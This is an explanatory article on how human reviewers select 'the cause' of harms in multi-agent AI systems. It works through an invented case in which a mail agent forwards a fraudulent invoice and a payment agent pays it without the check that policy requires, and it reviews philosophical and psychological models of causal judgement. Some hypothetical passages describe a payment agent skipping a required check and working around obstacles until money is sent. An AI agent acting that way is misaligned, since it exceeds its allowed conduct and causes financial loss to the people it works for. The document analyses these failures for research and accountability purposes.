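# How human reviewers choose "the cause" of incidents involving several AI agents

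## How a harm with many causes gets one named cause

Most accidents have several causes, but most accounts of them name one or two. Psychologists and philosophers use the term *causal selection* for picking one or a few of the many factors that produced an outcome and calling them its cause. This is different from finding out which factors produced the outcome. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, describe selection as a judgement about the relative importance of causes that people already know.

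Engineers, managers and regulators now name the cause of incidents involving AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending mail or moving money with little supervision. Several agents that work on a task together, or affect one another's work, form a *multi-agent system*. When such a system does harm, the users who gave the agents instructions and permissions, the developers who built them, and any outsiders who tried to trick them may also have contributed.

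In an invented case, a fraudster emails a company an invoice from a supplier that does not exist. The company's mail agent classifies the message as an ordinary bill and forwards it to a payment agent, which pays it without checking the supplier against the company's records. The company loses $40,000. Months earlier, an employee had given the payment agent broad permission to pay invoices without asking anyone.

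### One test, four identical answers

The obvious way to look for the cause is to ask whether the loss would have happened without each factor. Without the false invoice, there would have been nothing to pay. If the mail agent had held the message back, the payment agent would never have received it. A check would have found no such supplier. With a narrower permission, the payment would have needed approval from a person, who in this example would have refused it. All four factors were necessary, so they are all *contributing causes*, meaning factors without which the harm would not have happened or would have been less likely.

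Lawyers call this the but-for test. Each answer relies on a *counterfactual*, a way events could have gone but did not. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, write such cases as equations over variables that take the value 1 if an event occurs and 0 if it does not. For the invoice, let F stand for the fraud, M for the forwarding, P for the unchecked payment, E for the employee's permission and L for the loss:

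L = min(F, M, P, E)

L is 1 only when all four are 1, so setting any one of them to 0 makes L 0. Swapping any two letters on the right leaves the equation unchanged, so it gives no reason to name the payment agent rather than the employee. A report that names one of them does so for a reason outside the equation.

A case has a *conjunctive structure* if every factor was necessary and a *disjunctive structure* if any one of them was enough. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example of a forest fire, very wet wood may need both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match to burn, while drier wood burns with either. The company's case would be disjunctive if two payment agents could each release money alone and both approved the false invoice. The equation would then be L = max(P₁, P₂), and neither approval would count as a cause under the but-for test, because the loss would still occur if one were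 removed. Under the definition that Halpern and Hitchcock use, both approvals count as causes, because the loss depends on each one in a situation where the other is absent.

Backups cause a similar problem for the but-for test. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink while a second assassin stands ready to do it if the first does not. The victim would have died anyway, yet the first assassin plainly caused the death. Likewise, if the company runs a fallback agent that retries unpaid invoices overnight, a reviewer who applied the test mechanically would clear the agent that actually sent the money, because the fallback agent would have sent it later.

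The count of four leaves out other facts that pass the test, such as the bank processing the transfer and the company having $40,000 in its account. Some omissions come from the record rather than from anyone's judgement. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a model with no variable for lightning can never yield lightning as a cause. Similarly, a log that begins when the email arrives omits the permission the employee granted months earlier.

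### Mill and the absent sentinel

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill described the problem in *A System of Logic* (1843). His example is a person who eats a dish and dies, and would not have died otherwise. People call the dish the cause, although the person's constitution and state of health may have been just as necessary. Mill held that the "real Cause" was the whole set of conditions, and that nobody was entitled to call just one of them the cause. He thought the "capricious manner" in which people choose was the best evidence that the choice had no scientific ground.

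Mill nevertheless described some habits behind the caprice, and in the invoice case they lead to different answers. People favour the last event before the effect, here the payment. They also favour a condition the listener may not know about, so a finance director who has already heard about the fraud and the payment would want to hear about the permission. People also choose a cause to suit a purpose. Mill observed that when a chairman's casting vote decides a measure, people sometimes call the chairman the cause of everything that follows because they want to stress the chairman's individual responsibility, though that vote added no more than any other vote in favour.

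Another of Mill's examples applies to the payment agent. An enemy surprises an army, and people say it happened because the sentinel was off his post. Mill called this "the mere absence of a preventing cause", since the sentinel's absence did not create the enemy. A supplier check that never ran is the same kind of absence. Mill accepted that everyday speech treats such absences as the cause, but philosophers still disagree about whether they are causes at all. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a neighbour who fails to water a holidaymaker's flowers in hot, dry weather. Several authors hold that the weather killed the flowers, not the neighbour's negligence. A reviewer who shares that view will tend to name whoever, or whatever, acted as the cause, rather than a missing safeguard.

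David Lewis, whose 1973 theory of causation rests on counterfactuals, shared Mill's low opinion of selection and wrote that he had nothing to say about these "principles of invidious discrimination". Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, replies that experiments have since found regular patterns in which causes people pick, and that these patterns often serve a purpose, such as finding the best place to intervene. People can therefore select causes systematically without discovering which factor contributed most.

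### Abnormal conditions and deliberate acts

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to state the principles by which people select a cause. They started with a fire, which ordinary people would say was caused by a short circuit, a dropped cigarette or a lightning strike. People do not name oxygen, though the fire could not have burned without it. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws two principles from the book. People pick out what is abnormal, the thing that "makes the difference" between the accident and the usual run of events. They also give a special place to free, deliberate human acts.

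What counts as abnormal depends on the setting. Hart and Honoré noted that oxygen may well be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that takes special care to exclude it. By the same reasoning, a company will be inclined to name the fraud as the cause if it receives one false invoice in ten years, but the missing invoice check if it receives thirty a day.

Later authors explain abnormality through three kinds of *norms*. A statistical norm is a standard of what is usual. A prescriptive norm is a standard of what is allowed by morality, law or company policy. A functional norm is a standard of how a thing, such as a heart or a car engine, should work. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues give the example of two cars that collide at a junction after one drives through a green light and the other through a red. The crash needed both cars, but people readily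 name the one that ran the red light as the cause.

Norms can conflict. If most employees grant their payment agents the same broad permission that company policy forbids, the grant is statistically normal but breaks a prescriptive norm. Halpern and Hitchcock think that people easily switch between the different senses of "normal", treating what ought to happen as a proxy for what usually happens. They also conclude that people who agree on the whole causal structure of a case can still disagree about its cause, because they disagree about which alternatives are more normal. So two reviewers could accept every entry in the same log and name different causes.

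How a broken norm affects people's choice of cause also depends on how the causes combine. Woodward reports that people tend to select the abnormal factor when the outcome required all the factors (conjunctive cases), and the normal factor when any one would have been enough (disjunctive cases). Formal models of selection are meant to explain both tendencies by the alternatives people imagine, while some psychologists hold that a wish to blame the rule-breaker drives the causal judgement.

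Under Hart and Honoré's principle about deliberate acts, the fraud is the cause. When someone acts freely and knowingly to exploit an existing situation, that act breaks the causal connection between the harm and whatever created the situation, in this case the employee's permission. The two agents acted after the fraudster, but their steps were not free human acts, so they would not replace the fraud as the cause. Hart and Honoré were writing about people, and experiments would be needed to show whether reviewers also apply the principle to an AI agent that chooses its own means.

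They ran no experiments and relied on their own sense of how people use the word "cause". Critics objected that this might reflect only how lawyers talk. Summers argues that psychologists have since confirmed both principles, though the principles need refinement. The typical study gives ordinary people a short invented story and asks them about one person's part in it, and Woodward notes that the research has kept to rather simple everyday cases. A professional reviewer of an AI incident has a long log, colleagues, a template to fill in and perhaps a lawyer to consult, so the two principles are only plausible hypotheses about how that reviewer chooses a cause.

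### Four questions in one line

A report on the invoice might contain the line "Root cause: employee granted excessive permissions." A *root cause* is the factor that investigators name as the origin of an incident and try to fix. By writing this line, the reviewer chooses one cause, suggests who is to blame and directs the repair at permissions. The but-for test supports only the claim that the permissions contributed.

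| Factor | Does the loss happen without it? | Norm it may have broken | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster sends a false invoice | No | Prescriptive: the law forbids fraud | Report the fraudster to the police |
| Mail agent forwards it | No | Functional: the agent should hold back suspect bills | Better filtering |
| Payment agent pays unchecked | No | Prescriptive, if policy requires a check | A check that the agent cannot skip |
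| Employee gave broad permission | No | Prescriptive, if policy limits such grants | Narrower permissions |

What contributed to an incident is a question of facts and counterfactuals, and the answer can be long. Naming "the cause" means selecting from that answer, and the selection can include more than one factor. In two experiments, Konuk and colleagues found that people treat a pair of factors as a candidate cause in its own right, and that their judgement of the pair does not simply combine their judgements of its members. It is therefore natural to name "an unchecked payment under a broad permission" as the cause, though that still leaves out the mail agent and the fraudster.

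Who is to blame depends on what each person knew, owed to others and could have done. If the employee had granted the permission by accepting the default settings that the agent's vendor recommended, the permission would have been just as necessary to the loss, but the employee would have been much less blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, causing a harm is also neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. For example, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having caused the harm.

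The question *What should change?* concerns the future. The best repair may be a measure whose absence nobody would think to call a cause, such as a one-day hold on first payments to a new supplier. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argued that naming a cause typically serves to identify a suitable target for corrective action. Woodward takes this account of the purpose of selection seriously but finds that actual choices fit it imperfectly, because people sometimes select a cause that they should not select if their aim is to find the best intervention.

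In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants rate cause, blame, foreseeability and what would likely have happened without each party on separate scales from 0 to 100. Asking these questions separately lets researchers distinguish the answers, but a form with one box for "root cause" doesn't prompt reviewers to do the same.

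### What depends on the name

An *incident report* records what happened in an event, when it happened, what damage followed and how the organisation responded. A *postmortem* is an organisation's written account of what went wrong in an incident and why. It is usually meant to prevent a repeat, so the organisation tends to work on the causes it lists there. If the company names the mail agent as the cause and improves only the filter, a false invoice that arrives through a web form will still reach a payment agent that checks nothing.

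The choice of cause can also affect who pays for the harm. Carro and Lagnado call selecting the cause a critical first step in establishing liability for harms involving AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a claim against a negligent driver, which the law bars or reduces if the injured person's own negligence was also a cause. If the company sued the payment agent's vendor, the vendor could raise the same defence and cite the employee's permission as evidence. An insurer can also refuse to pay if the loss was not caused by the type of event its policy defines. A policy against outside fraud might cover the $40,000 if the cause was the fraudster but not if it was a software fault. The vendor, the company and the insurer would each have a reason to want the report to name a different cause, and none of them would need to misstate a fact to get it.

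Naming one cause per incident can also distort statistics. In a database with one field for "cause", reviewers could file the invoice case under fraud, software failure or human error, and each entry would be defensible. If a hundred companies suffered the same loss and most of their reviewers named the employee, most of the losses would be counted as human error, even though the agents had forwarded and paid a false invoice in every case.

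## Theory: how imagined alternatives decide which cause people pick

All four factors in the invoice case were necessary, so the but-for test gives a reviewer no reason to name the payment agent rather than the employee. One family of psychological theories, the counterfactual account of causal selection, explains the choice by the alternatives the reviewer imagines. People who think about an accident imagine only a few of the ways it could have gone differently, and they tend to name as the cause whatever they had to change to get a better ending. The account began as a verbal description, and later authors turned it into formulas that yield numbers for a case like the invoice.

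### From a broken norm to a named cause

Hitchcock and Knobe describe an early study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read about a Mr Jones, who died on his way home from work when a drugged teenager drove a truck through a red light. In one version Jones had left work early, and in the other he had taken a scenic route along a lake. Participants then completed the thought "if only..." on behalf of his family and friends. Readers of the first version mostly wished that Jones had left at his regular time, while readers of the second mostly wished that he had taken his regular route. Readers of the first version also knew that Jones sometimes drove by the lake, but they seldom wished that he had done so that day, though it would also have saved him.

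Kahneman and Dale Miller described the general pattern in 1986, in a remark that Halpern and Hitchcock quote. When people imagine an event not happening, they change its exceptional features more readily than its routine ones. An alternative's *counterfactual salience* is how readily it comes to mind.

Hitchcock and Knobe built their account of causal selection on this tendency. In the invoice case, the payment agent pays without checking the supplier, although company policy requires a check. This breach leads the reviewer to imagine the agent following the policy. In that version, the check finds no such supplier, the payment stops and the company keeps its $40,000. Because the outcome changes, the reviewer judges the unchecked payment to be a cause. The company would also have kept its money if the mail agent had held the bill back, but forwarding what looked like an ordinary bill was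 not unusual, so the reviewer may never imagine that alternative.

The habit of imagining normal alternatives is useful. In an example from Hitchcock and Knobe, a student who failed a test would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more useful for her to think about drinking less the night before. Common alternatives are worth considering because they are likely to come up again, and alternatives in which people follow the rules are worth considering because people usually want to bring them about. Hitchcock and Knobe therefore propose that people give each possibility a single degree of normality, which combines how common it is with how proper it is.

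### Ranking the alternatives

Halpern and Hitchcock made the account formal by adding to the equations a ranking of "worlds" from more to less normal. Each world assigns a value to every variable. A factor is a cause only if there is a world, called a witness, in which the factor is changed and the outcome does not occur. The witness must be at least as normal as what actually happened, and the factor with the most normal witness is the best candidate for "the" cause.

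Their worked example comes from an experiment about a university department where a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen for an important message. The shortage would not have happened unless both had taken a pen, so the equation has the same form as the one for the invoice. The witness for the professor is a world in which the professor leaves the pen and the assistant takes one, which follows the rules. The witness for the assistant is a world in which the assistant goes without and the professor takes one. The first world is more normal, so the professor ranks higher as a cause, and most people name the professor.

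The ranking affects only which possibilities count for more. The equations still determine what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In the case of the unwatered flowers, someone who regards doing nothing as normal ranks the world where the neighbour waters them below the actual one, so the neighbour's omission has no admissible witness. Someone who thinks the neighbour had promised to water the flowers ranks the world with watering above the actual one.

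The theory has some gaps for an incident reviewer. It allows two worlds to be incomparable, which may well happen when a broad permission is common among employees but against policy. It ranks the candidates but doesn't measure how far apart they are. It also requires norms that people can apply before they know the cause. A rule such as "agents must not cause losses" doesn't help, because a reviewer would have to know what caused the loss to know who broke the rule.

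### A formula for causal strength

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, replaced the ranking with a quantity. They suppose that a person judging a factor imagines many versions of the event, some with the factor and some without. The share of imagined versions that contain the factor, p, is closer to 1 the more normal the factor is.

The person applies a different test to each kind of version. If the factor is absent, the test is for necessity: with everything else as it really was, does the outcome disappear? If the factor is present, the test is for sufficiency: with everything else free to vary, does the outcome still occur? The factor's causal strength is the share of these tests that it passes in the long run:

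strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

Take a conjunctive structure with two factors, and let q be the normality of the second. Without the first factor the outcome never occurs, so its necessity is 1. With the first factor in place, the outcome occurs only when the second is there too, so its sufficiency is q. The strength of the first factor is therefore:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × q = (1 − p) + pq

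Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, rearranged this as 1 − p(1 − q), which makes two effects easy to see. If p falls, the first factor's strength rises. This is *abnormal inflation*, the rise in a factor's causal rating when that factor breaks a norm in a conjunctive structure. If q falls, the first factor's strength drops. This is *supersession*, the fall in a factor's causal rating because another factor broke a norm.

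Suppose the loss needed only two things, an unchecked payment with a normality of 0.2 and a broad permission with a normality of 0.9. The payment has a strength of 0.8 + 0.18 = 0.98, and the permission has a strength of 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28. If the company had banned such permissions, reducing the permission's normality to 0.3, the permission's strength would rise to 0.76 and the payment's would fall to 0.86, although the payment agent did the same thing in both cases.

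The formula gives a different result for a disjunctive structure, such as the case of two payment agents that both approve the false invoice. Neither approval was necessary, so necessity is 0. Each approval guarantees the payment, so sufficiency is 1:

strength = (1 − p) × 0 + p × 1 = p

Here a factor that breaks a norm becomes a weaker cause, an effect called *abnormal deflation*. If only one of the two agents had authority to approve the invoice, that agent is the stronger cause under the formula.

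This prediction is a useful test because it is strange. If people called someone a cause because they wanted to blame that person, we would expect them to rate the rule-breaker higher, or at least no lower. Icard and colleagues derived abnormal deflation from their formula and then found it in two experiments. They did not test whether people imagine many versions of an event, and the formula would work just as well if p only measured how normal a factor seems.

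### The invoice in numbers

Icard and colleagues worked out only the case of two factors and named larger sets as a next step. The natural extension to four is to say that a factor is sufficient when the other three are all present. If the factors are independent, the chance of that is the product of their three p values. Multiplying by the factor's own p gives:

strength = (1 − p) + (the product of all four p values)

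The factors in the invoice case are not quite independent, because the payment agent could not have paid an invoice that never reached it. To keep the calculation simple, "unchecked payment" means that the agent would pay any invoice it received without checking it.

The p values below are invented. The fraud gets 0.05, because false invoices are illegal and this company rarely receives them. The unchecked payment gets 0.2, because the agent is supposed to check and usually does. The permission gets 0.9, because most employees grant the same one, and the forwarding gets 0.95, because the mail agent passes on nearly every bill. The product of the four values is 0.00855, which gives strengths of about 0.96 for the fraud, 0.81 for the unchecked payment, 0.11 for the permission and 0.06 for the forwarding.

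The same calculation shows why nobody mentions the bank. If the bank processes 999 out of every 1,000 transfers and is added as a fifth necessary factor, its strength is about 0.01.

If the reviewer then finds a clause in the company's security policy that forbids broad payment permissions, and lowers the permission's p from 0.9 to 0.3, its strength rises from 0.11 to about 0.70. The mechanism hasn't changed. The log entries and the equation are the same, and a narrower permission would still have prevented the loss. Only the reviewer's view of what the employee should have done is different.

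The fraud is still the strongest cause, with a strength of 0.95. But at a company that receives false invoices every day, the fraud's p might be 0.95. If the permission's p stays at 0.3, the strengths become about 0.85 for the unchecked payment, 0.75 for the permission and 0.10 for the fraud. The formula only gives each factor a strength, so predicting which one a reviewer will record as the "root cause" requires a further assumption, such as that the reviewer picks the strongest.

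### Correlation across imagined cases

In *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, Quillien and Lucas offer a rival model without separate tests for necessity and sufficiency. They propose that people imagine many versions of an event and judge how strongly the factor and the outcome are associated across them. In simple cases such as these, the measure is a correlation, which is 1 if the two always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated.

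They also have a different view of which versions people imagine. Someone who wonders how one particular afternoon might have gone does not start from a blank page, so the imagined versions stay close to what happened. For each factor, people keep the actual value with probability s and otherwise draw a fresh one according to how likely it was. A factor that did occur therefore appears in a share r of the imagined versions:

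r = s + (1 − s)p

Setting s to 0.73 fit their experiments best. The fraud then appears in about 74% of imagined versions, even though its p is only 0.05.

The correlation for the invoice follows from these shares. Let R be the product of the four r values, which is the share of imagined versions that end in a loss. Every loss includes the factor, so the covariance of factor and loss is R − rR, or R(1 − r). Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(r(1 − r)) and √(R(1 − R)), gives:

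correlation = √[R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))]

The table puts the two models side by side, using the same invented p values.

| Factor | p | Strength | Strength if the permission's p is 0.3 | Correlation | Correlation if the permission's p is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster sends a false invoice | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Payment agent pays unchecked | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
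| Employee gave broad permission | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Mail agent forwards it | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

A strength of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.45 are on different scales, so only the order of the factors and how their scores change are worth comparing. The order is the same in both models, and in both the policy breach makes the permission a much stronger cause. The models differ in how the breach affects the other factors. In the first, supersession almost disappears when several unlikely factors were all necessary, because the product of the p values is so small that each factor's strength is close to 1 − p. In the second, the fraud and the unchecked payment both become noticeably weaker causes as the permission becomes stronger. If the second model is right, a reviewer who discovers that the employee broke a policy will also see the fraud as less of a cause.

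The correlation model also suggests a reason for Hart and Honoré's principle that people favour deliberate acts as causes. Quillien and Lucas describe a boy who breaks a vase by kicking a ball. If he meant to break it, he would have adjusted his aim if the vase had stood further left, so the kick and the breakage occur together in many imagined versions of the event. If it was an accident, a small change would have saved the vase. A fraudster who would have tried another route after a blocked email resembles the boy who meant to break the vase. So does a payment agent that works around obstacles until the money has gone out, whether or not anyone would call its conduct deliberate.

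### Where the models disagree

Suppose a company releases a payment when any three of its four agents approve, and all four approve a false invoice. Two strict agents each approve such an invoice one time in ten, and two lenient agents each approve it nine times in ten. No single approval was necessary, so in the model of Icard and colleagues an agent's causal strength is its probability of approving multiplied by its sufficiency. Using those odds directly, this is about 0.08 for each strict agent and 0.15 for each lenient one. The correlation between an agent's approval and the payment is about 0.62 for each strict agent and 0.13 for each lenient one. The first model therefore scores the lenient agents higher, while the correlation model scores the strict agents higher. When Quillien and Lucas ran a game of chance with the same structure and odds, participants gave the unlikely events higher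 ratings.

The models also differ in another way in disjunctive cases. If one of the two payment agents that can each release money alone approves only a fifth of such bills, the first model gives it a strength of 0.2, whatever the other agent is like. In the second model, its correlation with the loss is about 0.15 if the other agent approves nine bills in ten, and about 0.42 if the other agent is equally strict. Morris and colleagues found a small effect in this direction, which the first model does not predict.

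In the correlation model, even an agent that took no part in an incident can affect how much another agent's action seems to be a cause. For example, a router might send a false invoice to one payment agent, which pays it, while a second payment agent never sees it. If the second agent usually catches false invoices, the router's choice is correlated with the loss across the imagined versions of the incident, so the choice should seem more of a cause. The model of Icard and colleagues does not predict that the second agent's usual record will matter. Ratings in a pinball-like game shifted slightly in the way that Quillien and Lucas expected, but the model of Icard and colleagues fitted slightly better in another of Quillien and Lucas's experiments.

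### Rules that made no difference

In both models, a broken rule matters because keeping it could have changed the outcome. In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) question this using what they call silly norms, such as a rule that allows rollerbladers on a footpath unless they are wearing a grey shirt. If a skater in a grey shirt collides with a pedestrian, a different shirt would not have prevented the collision, so under both models the breach should not affect judgements of the cause. Yet across five experiments with 2,688 participants, people rated agents who broke silly or irrelevant rules as more of a cause. Güver and Kneer conclude that a wish to blame rule-breakers biases causal judgement.

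A defender of the counterfactual account could answer that the skater could have obeyed the rule either by changing shirts or by staying off the footpath, and that staying off the footpath would have prevented the collision. This reply depends on evidence that people have the second alternative in mind. If Güver and Kneer are right, a payment agent would seem more responsible for losing the $40,000 if it had ignored a rule about file names, even though the file's name had nothing to do with the loss.

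### Choosing p for a new kind of agent

Neither model includes a way to set p when the factor is the behaviour of an unfamiliar AI agent. Icard and colleagues assume that p rises with both how common and how proper a factor is, but they leave open how the two combine. Quillien and Lucas's formula includes only probability, and they list moral norms and people's knowledge among the influences it omits. In many of the experiments, the researchers supplied the odds, for example by showing participants how many coloured balls a box contained, whereas the reviewer of an AI incident has to estimate them.

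People have long experience of what drivers do at red lights, but little or none of a payment agent that the company installed last month. A reviewer could compare the agent's conduct with its earlier runs, with other agents built on the same language model, or with the clerks who used to do the job. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a related debate among psychologists about whether causal judgements depend on what is typical of the individual or of the population it belongs to.

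The choice of baseline can change which cause a reviewer picks. Suppose this agent has skipped the supplier check in 80% of its runs, while human clerks skip it 2% of the time. Judged against the agent's own record, the unchecked payment has a p of 0.8 and a strength of about 0.23. Judged against the clerks' record, it has a p of 0.02 and a strength of about 0.98. Under the correlation model, the strengths are closer, at 0.34 and 0.63. A reviewer familiar with the agent's habits may therefore look elsewhere for the cause, while one who once managed the clerks may name the agent.

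Halpern and Hitchcock do not think such choices are arbitrary. A lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm has to defend a standard of normal conduct, and a reviewer could do the same by stating which comparison the report relies on. Otherwise, an outsider can explain almost any named cause by picking a suitable p afterwards. To test either model on real incident reports, researchers would need to measure what reviewers regard as normal before learning which cause the reviewers named.

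Reviewers also have to decide which factors to vary. Quillien and Lucas point out that when a houseplant dies, people do not consider that the Pope could have watered it, although that would have saved the plant. They leave open how people select which possibilities to consider. An *execution trace*, the step-by-step log of what agents wrote, did and received, may hold thousands of entries. The formulas apply only to the entries that the reviewer has already picked out as possible causes.

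## Laboratory experiments with people and simple machines

In most experiments on causal selection, researchers choose the possible causes in advance. They write a short story or design a simple game in which two to four factors lead to an outcome, explain how the factors combine, and ask participants what caused the outcome. Then they change only one detail, such as whether somebody had permission to act. If the answers differ, that detail affected people's choice of cause.

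### The professor and the last pens

Knobe and Fraser (2008) wrote the story about the receptionist's pens that Halpern and Hitchcock later used as their worked example. In the full version, professors typically take the pens despite the rule, and the receptionist has repeatedly emailed them about it. Participants still agreed more strongly that the professor had caused the shortage than that the assistant had.

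*The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) points out that statistics cannot explain this answer, because the two acts were equally typical and each raised the chance of a shortage by the same amount. They differed only in whether the person was allowed to act. If the same holds for incident reviewers, an employee who gives a payment agent a forbidden permission may look like the cause even if most colleagues have done the same.

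In a later experiment, the rule allowed professors to take pens too, and participants were less inclined to name the professor as the cause. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) describes this result and several extensions. Children as young as five showed the same pattern with a simplified story. In another study, people who thought abortion was wrong were more likely to judge that a doctor who performed one had caused a further outcome. This fits Halpern and Hitchcock's view that disagreement about norms can become disagreement about the cause.

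Kirfel and colleagues (2021) found that participants could also infer information about norms from a statement about what caused an outcome. A report that names the employee's permission as the cause may therefore lead readers to think the employee broke a rule, even if it mentions no rule.

### A breach by someone else

In the American case of *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller was not the cause of the injury because the mother and aunt had been negligent. Their conduct changed the court's view of the seller, although his own actions were the same either way.

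*Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments that looked for this effect, called supersession. In the first, 60 people read about Sue and Bill, whose actions together produced an outcome that was neither good nor bad. Sue did the same harmless thing in both versions of the story, while Bill did something harmless in one and something morally wrong in the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Sue had caused the outcome, and they agreed less when Bill had done wrong.

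The neutral outcome tested whether people lower Sue's rating only to clear her of blame for something bad. If so, her rating shouldn't fall when nothing bad has happened. The third experiment used a disjunctive structure, in which Sue's action would have been enough whatever Bill did. The counterfactual account therefore predicts no supersession, and the results matched this prediction. In the fourth experiment, supersession occurred when the varied action was unusual rather than immoral.

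In the invoice example, these results suggest that reviewers will see the employee's permission as less of a cause if they learn that the payment agent ignored company policy. But if two payment agents could each have released the money alone, learning that one of them broke policy should do little to make the other seem less of a cause.

### Two breaches at once

Most incidents with several parties involve more than one broken rule. To study how people judge causes in such cases, Gill and colleagues varied the conduct of two characters, Sam and Brook, in five stories. They recruited 1,000 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and gave each of them one version of one story. In one story, a library has two copies of a new bestseller. Depending on the version, Sam and Brook each either borrow a copy properly or slip one into a bag because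 unpaid late fees bar them from borrowing. A third reader then finds no copies left. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Sam had caused this.

A second study used scenarios about parts of a machine or a body instead of people. Its 3,000 participants read, for example, about a machine that buzzes only if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time. Each wire was either supposed to touch the battery or touched it because of a malfunction. Participants rated to what extent the machine buzzed because the red wire touched the battery.

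The table shows how much the rated factor's score changed from the version in which both factors conformed to the norm. The figures for two breaches follow from the effect sizes that Gill and colleagues report.

| What broke a norm | Sam's rating (moral norms) | The part's rating (norms of proper functioning) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other factor | −0.88 | −1.49 |
| Only the rated factor | +2.30 | +0.98 |
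| Both factors | +1.87 | +0.06 |

Both inflation and supersession appear, but the size of each depends on what the other person or part did. Stealing the book raised Sam's rating by 2.30 points if Brook had borrowed properly and by 2.75 if Brook had stolen too. Brook's theft lowered Sam's rating by 0.88 points if Sam had borrowed properly, but by only 0.43 if Sam had also stolen. This dependence, which statisticians call an interaction, was modest, at 0.45 points for people and 0.57 for parts. Gill and colleagues estimate that a study of moral norms would need about 1,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

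Icard and colleagues' model predicted this interaction before anyone had looked for it. In that model, the other factor's normality matters only when people test whether the rated factor was sufficient, and they run that test less often when the rated factor has broken a norm. The correlation model predicts the interaction only under particular assumptions about how normal each act is.

These results also count against the idea that people divide a fixed amount of causation among the parties. If they did, Brook's rating would have to fall by as much as Sam's rose when Sam stole. But when Brook was also a thief, Sam's theft raised Sam's rating more and lowered Brook's less than when Brook was not.

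Suppose the employee's permission was against policy and the payment agent also skipped a required check. If reviewers treat the agent like a person in these stories, both factors will look much more like causes than if nobody had broken a rule, and neither breach will do much to excuse the other. Someone else's breach excuses a party that followed every rule about twice as much as it excuses a party that broke one. The vendor of an agent that followed every rule would therefore gain more by drawing attention to the customer's policy violation than the vendor of an agent that broke one.

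The result is different if reviewers treat agents as malfunctioning parts. When both parts malfunctioned, participants rated each almost exactly as they did when both worked properly. A reviewer who finds that every agent in a chain malfunctioned might therefore have no strong reason to single out any of them. The two studies used different stories and questions, so the contrast between people and parts is only suggestive. Each participant also rated a single factor, so neither study shows which factor people would have chosen if they could name only one.

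### Changing the odds

A factor can also be abnormal just because it is rare. Icard and colleagues wrote a story about a professor who will get new computers only if two university committees approve. In one version the budget committee almost always approves applications, and in another it almost never does. Both committees approve the professor's application in each version. When the budget committee's approval was rare, participants agreed more strongly that it had caused the professor to get the computers. When the story was changed so that either committee's approval was enough, they gave the stricter committee a lower rating, which is an example of abnormal deflation.

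Gill and colleagues note that in one of these story experiments, breaking a moral norm inflated ratings more than twice as much as rarity did. Incident reviewers may therefore give more weight to an agent breaking a written rule than to it departing from its usual behaviour.

Morris and colleagues gave the odds as numbers, whereas stories like this one use only words such as "almost never". In their game, a man called Joe drew one ball from each of two boxes without looking, and won a dollar if the left-hand ball was green and the right-hand one was blue. Pictures of the boxes showed the share of green and blue balls. The two shares varied independently from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points, giving 100 combinations. Joe always drew both colours and won. The 999 participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that drawing the green ball had caused the win, and most did so for five combinations.

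Ratings for the green ball rose as green balls became rarer (inflation) and fell as blue balls became rarer (supersession). With another 1,013 participants, Morris and colleagues changed the rule so that either colour was enough to win. Ratings for the green ball now fell as green balls became rarer (deflation). Nobody broke a rule or suffered harm in either game.

Morris and colleagues then compared the average rating for each combination with the predictions of several formulas. When Joe needed both balls, the formula of Icard and colleagues correlated with the ratings at 0.73. A simpler measure, how much learning about the green ball raises the probability of a win, did equally well. A version of Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking, adapted to give numbers, fitted less well. When either ball was enough, the formula of Icard and colleagues had the highest correlation, 0.64.

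None of the formulas predicted what happened when a draw was certain. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the green ball's average rating was 0.27 when every ball in the left box was green, but the trend in the other conditions suggested 0.41 to 0.44. When the blue ball was certain instead, the green ball's average rating was 0.70, higher than the expected 0.53 to 0.55. Icard and colleagues' formula also implies that supersession is strongest when the green ball is certain, but Morris and colleagues found no supersession in that case.

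People may treat something that always happens as part of the background, but see it as a possible cause if it happens only nearly always. If reviewers do the same, they could more easily overlook a payment agent that skips the supplier check in every run than one that skips it in nine runs out of ten, even though the first agent is more dangerous.

The correlations are for average ratings, and individual ratings varied far more. About 70% of the average ratings lay between 4 and 6 on the original scale, but only 20% of individual ratings did. A formula that predicts the average rating of fifty people may therefore predict poorly what one reviewer will write in a report.

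Gill and colleagues searched these data for the interaction they had found in their stories but did not find it. The interaction may occur only when people break rules or parts malfunction. Or participants may treat boxes of coloured balls as a mathematical puzzle and set aside the intuitions they use for stories.

### Who acted last

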